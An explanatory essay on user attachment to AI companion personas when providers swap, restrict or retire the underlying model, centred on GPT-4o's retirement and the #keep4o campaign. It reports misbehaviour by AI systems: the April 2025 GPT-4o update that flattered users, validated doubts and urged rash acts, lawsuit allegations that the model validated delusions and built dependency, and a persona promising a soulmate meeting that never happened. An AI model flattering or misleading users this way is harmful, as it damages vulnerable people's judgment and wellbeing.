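# User attachment and trust when the model behind an AI persona changes

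## What stays and what changes behind an AI persona

An AI persona is a named character in software, such as a companion in an app, an assistant with a personality, or a virtual performer on a streaming channel. It has a manner, often a voice and a face, and over time a history with its users. Its words usually come from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The provider, the company or person that runs the persona, can replace that model and keep everything else. Users who have grown attached to the persona may then find that it has the same name and stored history but talks like someone else.

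In the summer of 2024, a woman the press calls Ayrin created a boyfriend persona named Leo on ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025) reports that she spent up to 56 hours a week with Leo, studying for nursing exams, getting through gym sessions and having erotic chats. OpenAI then updated ChatGPT's models to improve engagement, and the replies changed, according to FlowingData's *falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025), which draws on Kashmir Hill's reporting for the New York Times. By the end of March 2025, Ayrin barely opened the app, though she was still paying $200 a month for it. The update was probably not the only cause, since she had made new friends and was falling for one of them. Nobody had deleted Leo, so explaining what happened to him requires separating the parts of the persona that stayed from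 those that changed.

### The parts, and who controls them

An AI companion that seems like a single entity to the user is usually made up of several components. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that different companies may supply these components and that the provider can change the interaction through each one separately. Lange lists models, instructions, filters, memory and routing. Providers can also change the interaction through further training, voice and avatar.

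| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Computes the words of each reply | Its developer makes it; the provider chooses which one to run |
| Further training | Adjusts the model's habits after its main training | The developer, or a provider with access to the weights |
| Standing instructions | Describe the character in text that accompanies every chat | The provider, and the user within limits the provider sets |
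| Stored memories | Carry facts and summaries from earlier chats into new ones | The user can often edit or delete them; the provider's software selects what to use |
| Safety filters | Block or redirect some messages and replies | The provider |
| Routing | Sends a message to one of several models | The provider |
| Voice and avatar | Give the persona a sound and a face | The provider supplies them; the user often picks |

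Further training is the hardest of these changes to see from outside, and the product can keep its name throughout. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how the company trained a model further to respond better to, among others, users with an unhealthy emotional attachment to it. Some developers also publish a "constitution" or "model spec", a statement of the character they are training for. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) treats such documents as one in a series of design choices, starting with the selection of training data, from which a persona emerges.

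Users have the most control over memory, but that control is partial. A ChatGPT user can correct saved memories, delete them or switch the feature off. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the software decides which information is relevant to a reply, and that the summary a user can inspect leaves things out. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". The model receives even a year of conversations with a companion as text that the software supplies.

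Routing can change the model during a conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that sends sensitive and emotional messages to a different model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch is temporary and works message by message, so a user talking to one persona about a bereavement could get replies from two models within a few minutes.

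Giving an AI persona a new voice doesn't change its words. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) describe an event-hosting agent with a male voice, for which a colleague requested a female alternative. They note that users might well hear two personalities even though the behaviour is identical.

### How a model swap alters behaviour

When a user sends a message, the provider's software assembles one long text, typically the standing instructions, the memories it has selected, the recent conversation and the new message. The model uses this text and its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A model swap, in which the underlying model is replaced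 while the persona stays available under its name, replaces the weights but can leave the assembled text unchanged.

An invented companion called Mira has instructions that read "warm, teasing, never lectures". Her memory file contains two lines: Dana makes terrible coffee, and Dana's sister Jo is in hospital. Dana types that it has been a bad day and that she has put the coffee on. The old model replies, "Your coffee? Haven't you suffered enough? Sit down. Is it Jo?" Given the same instructions, memory file and message, the new model replies, "I'm so sorry today was hard. A warm drink can really help. Would you like to talk about it, or would a distraction be better?"

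Both replies more or less follow the instructions. The old model's training had made a joke a likely opening after "teasing" and a mention of coffee, and the joke then made a blunt question about Jo likely. The new model's training has raised the probability of sympathy after any report of distress, so its reply opens with an apology, and every later word builds on that opening. The line about Jo was in the text both times, but it strongly affected the old model's reply and hardly affected the new model's. Dana notices only that Mira has become polite.

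*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) states that a change of model leaves most of the stored self-description in place but can alter how the system uses it. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They represent an agent as a triple, *A* = (*M*, Σ, *P*), where *M* is the model, Σ the persona description, memories and rules, and *P* the format of the task. Changing the model turns (*M*, Σ, *P*) into (*M*′, Σ, *P*). They count the agent as having drifted only if its behaviour changes more than it does between two runs of the same triple, which is sensible because language models vary from run to run.

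Their persona was a rule-abiding office assistant with three memories of refusing to cut corners. They loaded it onto three models with downloadable weights and collected 5,760 runs of workplace dilemmas, including control runs without the persona. Most runs added pressure to break a rule. When asked beforehand, every model professed strong commitment to the rules in every run. With the persona loaded, Gemma chose the compliant option in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 and GLM in 93.8. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM was within the noise, but Gemma differed from both by more than that. The persona file added 5.8 percentage points to Gemma's compliance and had no clear effect on the other two. Adding a paragraph which said that the agent's identity was unchanged despite new infrastructure made no measurable difference.

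These effects are small, one of them barely distinguishable from zero, and obeying a compliance policy is very different from being a good companion. For companions, the useful finding is that a persona's own assurance that it is unchanged is very weak evidence. Measurements closer to personality are consistent with this. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) ran ten personas through three games and scored how steadily each kept its behavioural profile across them. A "confident, decisive" persona scored +0.73 on a LLaMA model and −0.15 on GPT-OSS, so an instruction that keeps a character steady on one model may fail to do so on another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training changes the effects of a persona instruction unevenly, so a provider can't compensate simply by making the instructions stronger or weaker. The size of the change between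 versions also varies by company. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the largest gap between versions, averaged across 40 personality traits, was 0.26 for the ChatGPT models it compared and 0.13 for both Google's Gemini and Anthropic's models.

Brennan and Cheong roughly reversed Kang's experiment by building seventeen characters on one model. When asked how to give feedback on a friend's weak novel, a sceptical character and an earnest one gave nearly the same advice in very different voices. On a second question, about a colleague who steals credit, the sceptic added self-protective steps such as documenting the evidence first. This is a case study on a handful of prompts. If the result holds more widely, the written character determines delivery and emphasis while the model supplies much of the substance, so swapping the model could change the advice even if the voice stays familiar.

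An agent's memories also affect its character. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when an agent with an authoritarian persona was given the memories of a milder one, its measured personality landed between the two. But memories may not survive a model swap intact, because a model often wrote them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models summarise 48 invented histories and then answer questions from each other's notes. Compared with using its own notes, one model's accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points when it used the other's, while the other model's fell by 13.28. The average loss did not pass the five-point threshold they had set in advance, so the study does not show that swaps damage memory in general. Facts stored in a fixed schema, such as "project A, deadline,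 Friday", transferred almost perfectly, but a private joke does not fit that kind of schema.

### Swap, restriction, withdrawal

Users describe quite different events with the same word. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a man with a romantic companion said that OpenAI had "lobotomized" it by withdrawing GPT-4o, the model he had built it on. A respondent in *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used the same word for the effect of new guardrails. Three kinds of event need to be distinguished from the start, though finer classifications exist.

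A model swap changes the system that generates the persona's words. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and simultaneously retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). A restriction changes what the persona may do. In February 2023, Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, removed sexually explicit roleplay, and Lange recounts that returning users called their companions "cold" and "a different person". Providers can impose a restriction with a filter, new instructions or further training, and further training also changes the model.

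In a withdrawal, users lose access to the persona, the model or the service. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, and her AI companion, Ai Rui. On 15 July 2026, the day new Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect, at least two large platforms shut down user-made companions. Ai Rui had just asked Cheng for her stewed beef for dinner. When Cheng typed that she was on her way home, the app displayed a message that the agent no longer existed.

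The same decision can be a withdrawal of the model and a swap for the persona. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after the August protests, then retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). For a persona that had run on GPT-4o, this was a swap, because the user could carry on in ChatGPT with a newer model and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm with new controls. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API at that point, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

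A persona can also change without any announcement, and such a change is weak evidence that the model was swapped. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes how a woman named Small went to a beach to meet the soulmate that Solara, her ChatGPT persona, had promised. No one came. When she asked why, ChatGPT apologised in its generic voice, and shortly afterwards Solara's voice returned with a new explanation. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed discussions on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and in 22 percent of those about models, users reported personality drift within a single model version.

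### The performer behind the avatar

VTubers, who stream as animated avatars, present a similar problem. A performer (in Japanese *nakanohito*, "the person inside") voices and moves the avatar. An agency that owns the character can replace the performer and keep the name, design, backstory and archive of old streams. The avatar corresponds to an AI companion's face and voice, the character notes to its standing instructions, and the performer to the underlying model.

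*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined posts by companion users, many of whom distinguish the companion from the model that runs it. Some describe the model as a medium through which the companion communicates. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) names two things that can persist: *character continuity*, where a recognisable character recurs, and *bearer continuity*, where the same underlying individual or process carries that character. A recast VTuber may keep character continuity but lose bearer continuity.

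The parallel fails at the performer. She is a person with a life and interests outside the role, who can fall ill, quarrel with the agency, refuse a script or leave, and fans who protest at a recasting may be protesting on her behalf. Whether a language model has interests of any kind is disputed; that it has no rent to pay is not. She can also take her own memories and some of her audience to a new avatar, whereas a companion's memories usually sit in the provider's files. And she plays a few roles at most, while one model may supply the words for millions of conversations at once. (An AI system runs some VTubers, and then the case is an ordinary model swap with an audience.)

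### Attachment, parasocial relationship, trust and dependence

*Attachment* is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to the persona and is distressed by losing it. A *parasocial relationship* is a largely one-sided bond that an audience member forms with a media figure. *Trust* is willingness to rely on the persona or its provider, based on expectations of how each will behave. *Dependence* is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other support or activities.

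Parasocial relationships, attachment, trust and dependence can each occur without the others. A viewer who knows all of a VTuber's running jokes but wouldn't mind if she retired has a parasocial relationship without attachment. The term "parasocial" doesn't fit Cheng Yu's attachment to Ai Rui well, because Ai Rui's replies were to her alone. An accountant may trust a chatbot on tax rules without caring which model answers, and a student who can't start an essay without a chatbot may depend on it without liking or believing it.

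Companion users also often distinguish between trusting the companion and trusting its provider. Many of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed thought OpenAI was inconsiderate towards them and copied their companions' memories and instructions to a competitor's service, where one found hers "maybe a little less poetic". They remained attached to their companions after leaving the provider. Another said the relationship had helped with being "more social with humans", which, if accurate, is attachment without dependence. Time spent is a poor test of dependence, since Ayrin drifted away from her companion within months despite spending 56 hours a week with it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, argues that attachment turns into dependence on the platform when the company alone controls access, memory and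 the model's behaviour.

Three views of what providers owe users follow from these facts. The first is that people who have built a relationship with a persona are owed continuity and a say before it changes. The second is that providers must remain free to change or retire a model, especially when the old one does harm, and owe users at most a decent transition. The third is that providers are already at fault when they invite users to commit personally to something the provider alone can rewrite. The views differ on whether people are attached to the character or to whatever generates it, whether they can tell when that has changed, and what harm secrecy does if they can't. They also differ on how badly a change hurts users, whether warning or support helps, and whether keeping the old model available protects its users or makes them more dependent.

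## The view that users are owed continuity and a say

People who hold this view argue that a provider must warn users and give them some choice before it ends or alters a persona. They reason that the bond is real to the user, that the provider invited it, and that the user has put time and work into it. On this view the duty is owed to the user, so it doesn't depend on whether the AI feels anything.

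*Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes two people who value their AI companions. Chris Smith, a trucking manager in Oklahoma, credits his ChatGPT companion Sol with helping him eat better, pay off debt and treat his girlfriend better. Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother, considers herself married to a companion called Lucian and says their conversations helped her get over an abusive relationship. She was also working with a therapist to cut her time with Lucian from 15 hours a day to eight, so someone can value a relationship with a companion even when it takes up too much of her life.

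The claim that OpenAI invited such bonds relies mainly on the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In the demonstration, the model laughed at jokes and let people interrupt it. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of selling companionship and then calling it dangerous. But Altman's one-word post is weak evidence that OpenAI offered users a permanent companion. The evidence is stronger for companion apps. Hausfeld's *Rights against erasure* notes that companies like Replika promote their companions as lifelong partners.

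For *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, Lin (2025) read posts by GPT-4o users on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Many had given their companion a name and talked to it daily for months. Lin argues that they valued the history they had built with it, which neither GPT-5 nor a fresh copy of GPT-4o could supply. Other users relied on GPT-4o for work, and one creative professional called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

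### The philosophical case

In *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends*, written before ChatGPT existed, Munn and Weijers (2021) argue that a company that enables emotional bonds with an AI and plans to profit from them should safeguard those bonds. They note that most definitions of friendship don't say a friend has to be human, so an AI that does enough of what friends do might count. Even sceptics who reject this, they argue, must at least admit after reading what Replika users write that many of them depend on the chatbot emotionally. They say that losing it will distress these users, and that those who see it as their best friend may suffer grief and even suicidal thoughts.

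The view rests mostly on users' emotional dependence, because this argument needs only a harm that the company could foresee. Munn and Weijers compare this harm to pollution. Some countries have product stewardship laws, which make companies responsible for the environmental harm a product causes over its whole life, because companies often ignore harm to other people until a law stops them. Users' distress at a shutdown would be another such harm.

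Their requests are modest. They want companies to state the risks of using the service as a friend, explain the possible effects of updates, give reasonable warning of significant changes or closure, and tell users where to find grief support. They don't ask a company to keep a companion running. They would start with voluntary commitments and turn to legislation if those fail. Even small changes can matter. When Replika's owner put some features behind a paywall in late 2020, many users found that their companion would no longer give them virtual hugs. The company called this an unintended side effect.

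This two-page opinion column takes its evidence about users largely from a Replika fan group with 34,000 members. That evidence shows that some people would be badly hurt, but not how many. Munn and Weijers (2023) later defended the friendship premise at greater length in *Can we be friends with AI?* and found no good objection in principle.

### GPT-4o from August 2025 to December 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed eight older models from ChatGPT. Old chats switched automatically to the closest GPT-5 equivalent when users reopened them, according to the release notes that Willison reproduced. A student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and a Reddit post calling the change a bait-and-switch drew 10,000 upvotes.

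OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers on 9 August. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman conceded in a post that abruptly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been "a mistake". In that admission he didn't mention people who had lost a companion, although he acknowledged elsewhere in the post how attached some users were.

Altman also assured users they would get ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). The #keep4o movement quotes him saying on a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that in November, when the company announced that one version of GPT-4o would leave the API (the interface through which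 other software calls a model), a spokesperson stressed that there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said it had brought the model back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, and that it had since built their feedback into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individuals. OpenAI then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who had moved a companion to that model for its improved personality had to move it again less than a month after losing GPT-4o.

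Campaigners also disputed OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent for daily use, because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and couldn't select GPT-4o. That is a fair objection to the denominator. The share is small, but 0.1 percent of 800 million is still 800,000 people who could be upset.

On 10 February the #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI restore access, release the text-only weights of the retired models and publish a signed apology. It threatened mass cancellations. OpenAI went ahead with the retirements, and on 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with placards and hundreds of paper cranes.

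The requests since then have mostly become smaller. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell access to a frozen copy as a "Legacy Tier". In late July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under an open licence or, failing that, a public promise not to delete them. A poster in OpenAI's developer forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asked only for disclosure of what happens to the weights. By 11 October the main petition, started in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures, while a petition for open weights had 472. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign.

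OpenAI is also removing GPT-4o from the API. On 14 October it gave three months' notice that it would shut down the two remaining main versions there on 14 January 2027. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The shutdown comes "without required notice", according to a complaint on the OpenAI Developer Community forum. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond that date through OpenAI's sales team.

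### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) provides the best evidence on what angered people in August 2025. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read all the posts and derived ten categories from them, and each then applied the categories to every post. Their agreement averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A post could fit several categories, and 59 percent fitted none.

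About 13 percent of posts (192) showed reliance on GPT-4o for work and other tasks, and about 27 percent (402) showed relational attachment. Ninety-three posts showed both. One person wrote to a companion named Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Reliance and attachment are not cleanly separated, because the appendix lists "parasocial bonding" under reliance while the main text gives it as an example of attachment.

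Lai suspected that losing the choice of model had turned private complaints into collective demands. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. To test the idea, Lai used word lists to score each post from 0 to 3 for language about lost choice. Lai used separate lists to flag posts that made demands about rights, consent or a say in decisions, and posts that expressed grief, attachment or betrayal.

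| Language about lost choice | Posts | Demanded rights | Expressed grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or implicit (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" or "imposed" (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned lost choice in any form were 1.85 times as likely to demand rights as posts that did not (27.7 versus 14.9 percent; 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio 1.28 to 2.68). Lai found no significant link with grief. For posts that scored 2 or 3, the ratio was 1.12, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.96, which is consistent with a moderate link in either direction.

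The rise in demands for rights comes from the 31 posts with coercive language, 16 of which contained such demands. Demands were no more common in posts that explicitly described the loss of choice without coercive words than in the rest. Lai therefore treats the rise as suggestive. A complaint about being denied a choice is also close in meaning to a demand for a say, so some association was likely even though the word lists didn't overlap. Accounts averaged almost four posts each, so a few campaigners who posted often could have had a large influence on the result.

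If the pattern holds, offering a choice of models would meet the demand for rights but might do little about the grief, which was roughly as common in posts that didn't mention choice as in those that did. The #keep4o movement reads far more into the study. Its press release says that Lai "proves" the revolt was a predictable reaction and that removing GPT-4o triggers a "neurological" bereavement. Lai measured associations between words in posts and did not study brain activity.

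The campaign's own analysis of 61,846 posts up to March 2026 also found both concerns. Among posts with a clear theme, 44 percent were about the company's power over its models, while the most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was a trusted relationship with it (36 percent). The #Keep4o Community, which has an obvious interest in the result, used a language model to label the posts.

### Four claims that campaigners run together

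Keeping a model can mean continuing to run it, releasing its weights or merely storing them. These options differ greatly in cost and in what they give the user. Storing the weights preserves the possibility of bringing GPT-4o back, but users can't talk to a model that is only stored. Releasing the weights would let others run it without OpenAI paying for the computing, but OpenAI would lose control over how they use it. Users of other models have begun to make the same demand. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, asks the company to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online.

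*Keep the persona* means carrying its manner and memories over to a new model. OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm partly do this, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some users tried to do it themselves. For others, no such transfer could work; one person in Lai's sample wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." An OpenAI developer quoted in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* said that random factors change a model's personality with every training run, so the company couldn't recreate GPT-4o's character even if it wanted to. That rules out a guarantee of the same character, but not of one that many users would accept.

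The least demanding claim is that companies should *give notice*, and it is the one Munn and Weijers argue for directly. Platformer proposes at least several months, except where a model risks catastrophic harm. ChatGPT users got no notice in August 2025 and 15 days in 2026. A warning would have given Hugh's user the chance to say goodbye and the creative professional time to test a replacement, without requiring OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o forever.

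*Give a choice* may be a less modest demand than it sounds. Users can choose between an old model and a new one only while the old one is running, so a permanent choice requires keeping the old model permanently. The petition *Let Users Choose* accepts this and offers conditions in return: adults only, an optional paid tier, and clear user responsibility for what happens in the chats. A more limited choice would let users decide when to move within a fixed period, or which successor takes over their companion. Any version would also have to rule out silent routing, which *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* complains about.

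### Does a paying customer have a claim to one version?

ChatGPT subscribers pay monthly for a service whose models change often. At first glance, they have no more right to GPT-4o than a restaurant's regulars have to last year's menu, and they can cancel if they dislike the change.

Altman's assurances weaken this objection for GPT-4o. He promised ample notice, and 15 days is hard to call ample, though saying there were "no plans" to retire the model was not a promise to keep it. The #keep4o movement alleges that OpenAI made these assurances to keep subscribers paying while it planned the retirement, but it offers a timeline and no direct evidence of intent. Its claim about notice does not depend on intent, since people may have renewed because of what Altman said.

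Where a provider has promised nothing, the argument has to appeal to users' reliance. A tenant on a monthly lease has no right to stay for life, but a landlord who changed the locks overnight would still wrong her, because he knew she had arranged her life around living there. OpenAI could say in August 2025 that the strength of users' attachment had surprised it, but not in January 2026, when its announcement acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users.

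Cancelling is also a poor remedy when the user can't take the companion with her. Someone who owns a discontinued camera can keep using it, whereas a ChatGPT user can keep her transcripts but not the model. BlueBeba, a campaigner who proposed an archival release of GPT-4o in October 2026, says users want to keep the finished model and aren't asking how it was made. Lai calls the wider problem "platform-bound companionship" and argues that protesters who saw the model as the companion had no way to leave with it. That is true of some users, but the companion users whom Lee and colleagues interviewed did move theirs to a competitor, with some loss.

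The objection therefore rules out a right to the same model indefinitely at the same price, but not a duty to give decent notice. The campaign proposes a Legacy Tier, in which users would pay extra to keep using a frozen GPT-4o, with a daily limit of, for example, 50,000 tokens on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one. If enough people subscribed, that would answer the complaint about cost. But a frozen model keeps its faults, and according to a Wall Street Journal report that Jones cites, GPT-4o was retired partly because its potential harms were difficult to limit.

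## The view that providers must be free to change or retire a model

People who hold this view would object to keeping GPT-4o unchanged because the users who miss a model most may be the ones it served worst. Users easily become attached to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, so their attachment is poor evidence that it does them any good.

They also point to the cost of keeping old models. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* notes that every additional model in a consumer product needs support, evaluation and safety monitoring, and takes up computing capacity. Much of that work is the same for a thousand users as for a million, so the cost per user rises as people leave. Old models also went through only the tests in use when they were released. A provider can add new filters or send sensitive messages to a newer model, but either change makes the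 companion somewhat different from the one the user wanted to keep.

Finally, a duty never to change a model would oblige the provider to keep every fault it later discovered.

### The April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o too flattering. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

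To see how this can go wrong, suppose a man tells the chatbot that he is quitting his job tomorrow to sell candles. The chatbot could cautiously ask about his savings or gush that he is brave. The cautious reply gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from the thumbs signal, while the gushing reply gets 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80 percent of the total, the cautious reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.42. If it makes up only 40 percent, the gushing reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.56, and training rewards flattery even though nobody asked for it.

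OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The resulting model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of GPT-4o had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Almost a year after GPT-4o's release, the company still had no sycophancy test in its launch process. It sided with the users and released the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

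The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI saw problems with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so users had the flattering model for about five days at most. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

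The episode strongly supports the freedom to correct a model. If OpenAI had owed users 15 days' notice, the model would have kept encouraging rash decisions during that time. Asking users' permission might not have helped either, since the early testers liked the model. Thumbs ratings, a kind of vote, probably made the problem worse, which complicates the case for giving users a say. But rating one reply is very different from choosing between two models after a month with each, and OpenAI responded by planning an opt-in trial phase in which volunteers could comment before a launch.

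But the trouble also came from an update. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, so the man with the candles had little reason to suspect that his chatbot's new enthusiasm came from a change in training. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The repair also depended on still having the previous version. A provider that deleted each model after replacing it couldn't have gone back within a day, so providers that want the freedom to correct mistakes have a reason to store old models for a while.

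Continuity also doesn't guarantee safety. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 changes by providers that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions. They rated the April update low on "relational discontinuity", meaning that it didn't remove or substantially restrict any features people used to maintain the relationship. A companion could therefore continue much as before while becoming considerably worse for its user.

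Rolling back the update restored a better model, but not necessarily a safe one. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before April, and the update made this much worse. By early May 2025, OpenAI had also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness under the same name, so anyone asking to keep GPT-4o has to specify a version.

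### What the lawsuits allege

On 3 February 2026, ten days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a California judge ordered twelve lawsuits against the company to proceed together. The order, published in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is procedural and doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. The plaintiffs' lawyers had described eight of the cases in a motion the previous November. Five of those eight are wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

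The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI fostered psychological dependency through ChatGPT's design, including its stored memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, efforts to prolong conversations and round-the-clock availability. In a separate *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no" and that the model validated whatever delusions users brought to it.

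Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florda had done so in June. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite some of its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependency. Their suits cover much more than GPT-4o. The coordinated California claims concern GPT-4o's design and deployment, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the private plaintiffs.

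The number of cases can't show that GPT-4o raised anyone's risk of suicide, because ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and some people in a group that large will kill themselves regardless of what a chatbot writes. The claims depend on what GPT-4o wrote to each person and how it affected them. But if even a few of the claims are right, OpenAI had a strong reason to change the model, despite the wishes of users who liked it.

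Such a change would be hard to make without hurting other users. The plaintiffs in these suits allege that memory, warmth and constant availability are defects, but these features are also much of what people value in a companion. Removing them all might leave little of the persona except its name.

One of the cases also supports caution about model changes, because the alleged harm followed one. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

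### OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring GPT-4o

When OpenAI announced the retirement, it cited the 0.1 percent daily share and said that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said that its newer models now had the improvements users had asked for, and that retiring old ones let it concentrate on the models most people use.

OpenAI did not list safety among these reasons. In the same announcement it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", which a company warning people about a dangerous product would be unlikely to do. The Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-4o's harms were hard to limit may still be correct, since a company with a dozen lawsuits pending would have an obvious reason not to mention it. But OpenAI can't justify 15 days' notice by citing an emergency it never declared, especially since it left the model available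 to developers.

Low usage is a legitimate reason to retire a model, but a weak reason to do it quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two more little-used models from ChatGPT. Its *Model Release Notes* say o3 will remain available for 90 days and GPT-4.5 for 30. If OpenAI could afford to run o3 for three more months, cost alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o's users got two weeks' notice.

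### Character.AI and its under-18 users

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of characters, most made by other users. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company was facing questions from regulators and several lawsuits, at least one connected to a teenager's suicide. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that under-18s made up about 10 percent of the platform's 20 million users.

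The company said the questions were about both the content teenagers might see and how open-ended chat in general affects them. Better filters would have addressed only the content. Protecting these users therefore meant ending their conversations, including any that were helping them.

Character.AI gave 27 days' notice before ending minors' chats with its characters. During that period it limited minors to two hours of chat a day, and the limit was due to fall further. They could still make videos and stories with the characters, and EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that they would be able to reread their old chats.

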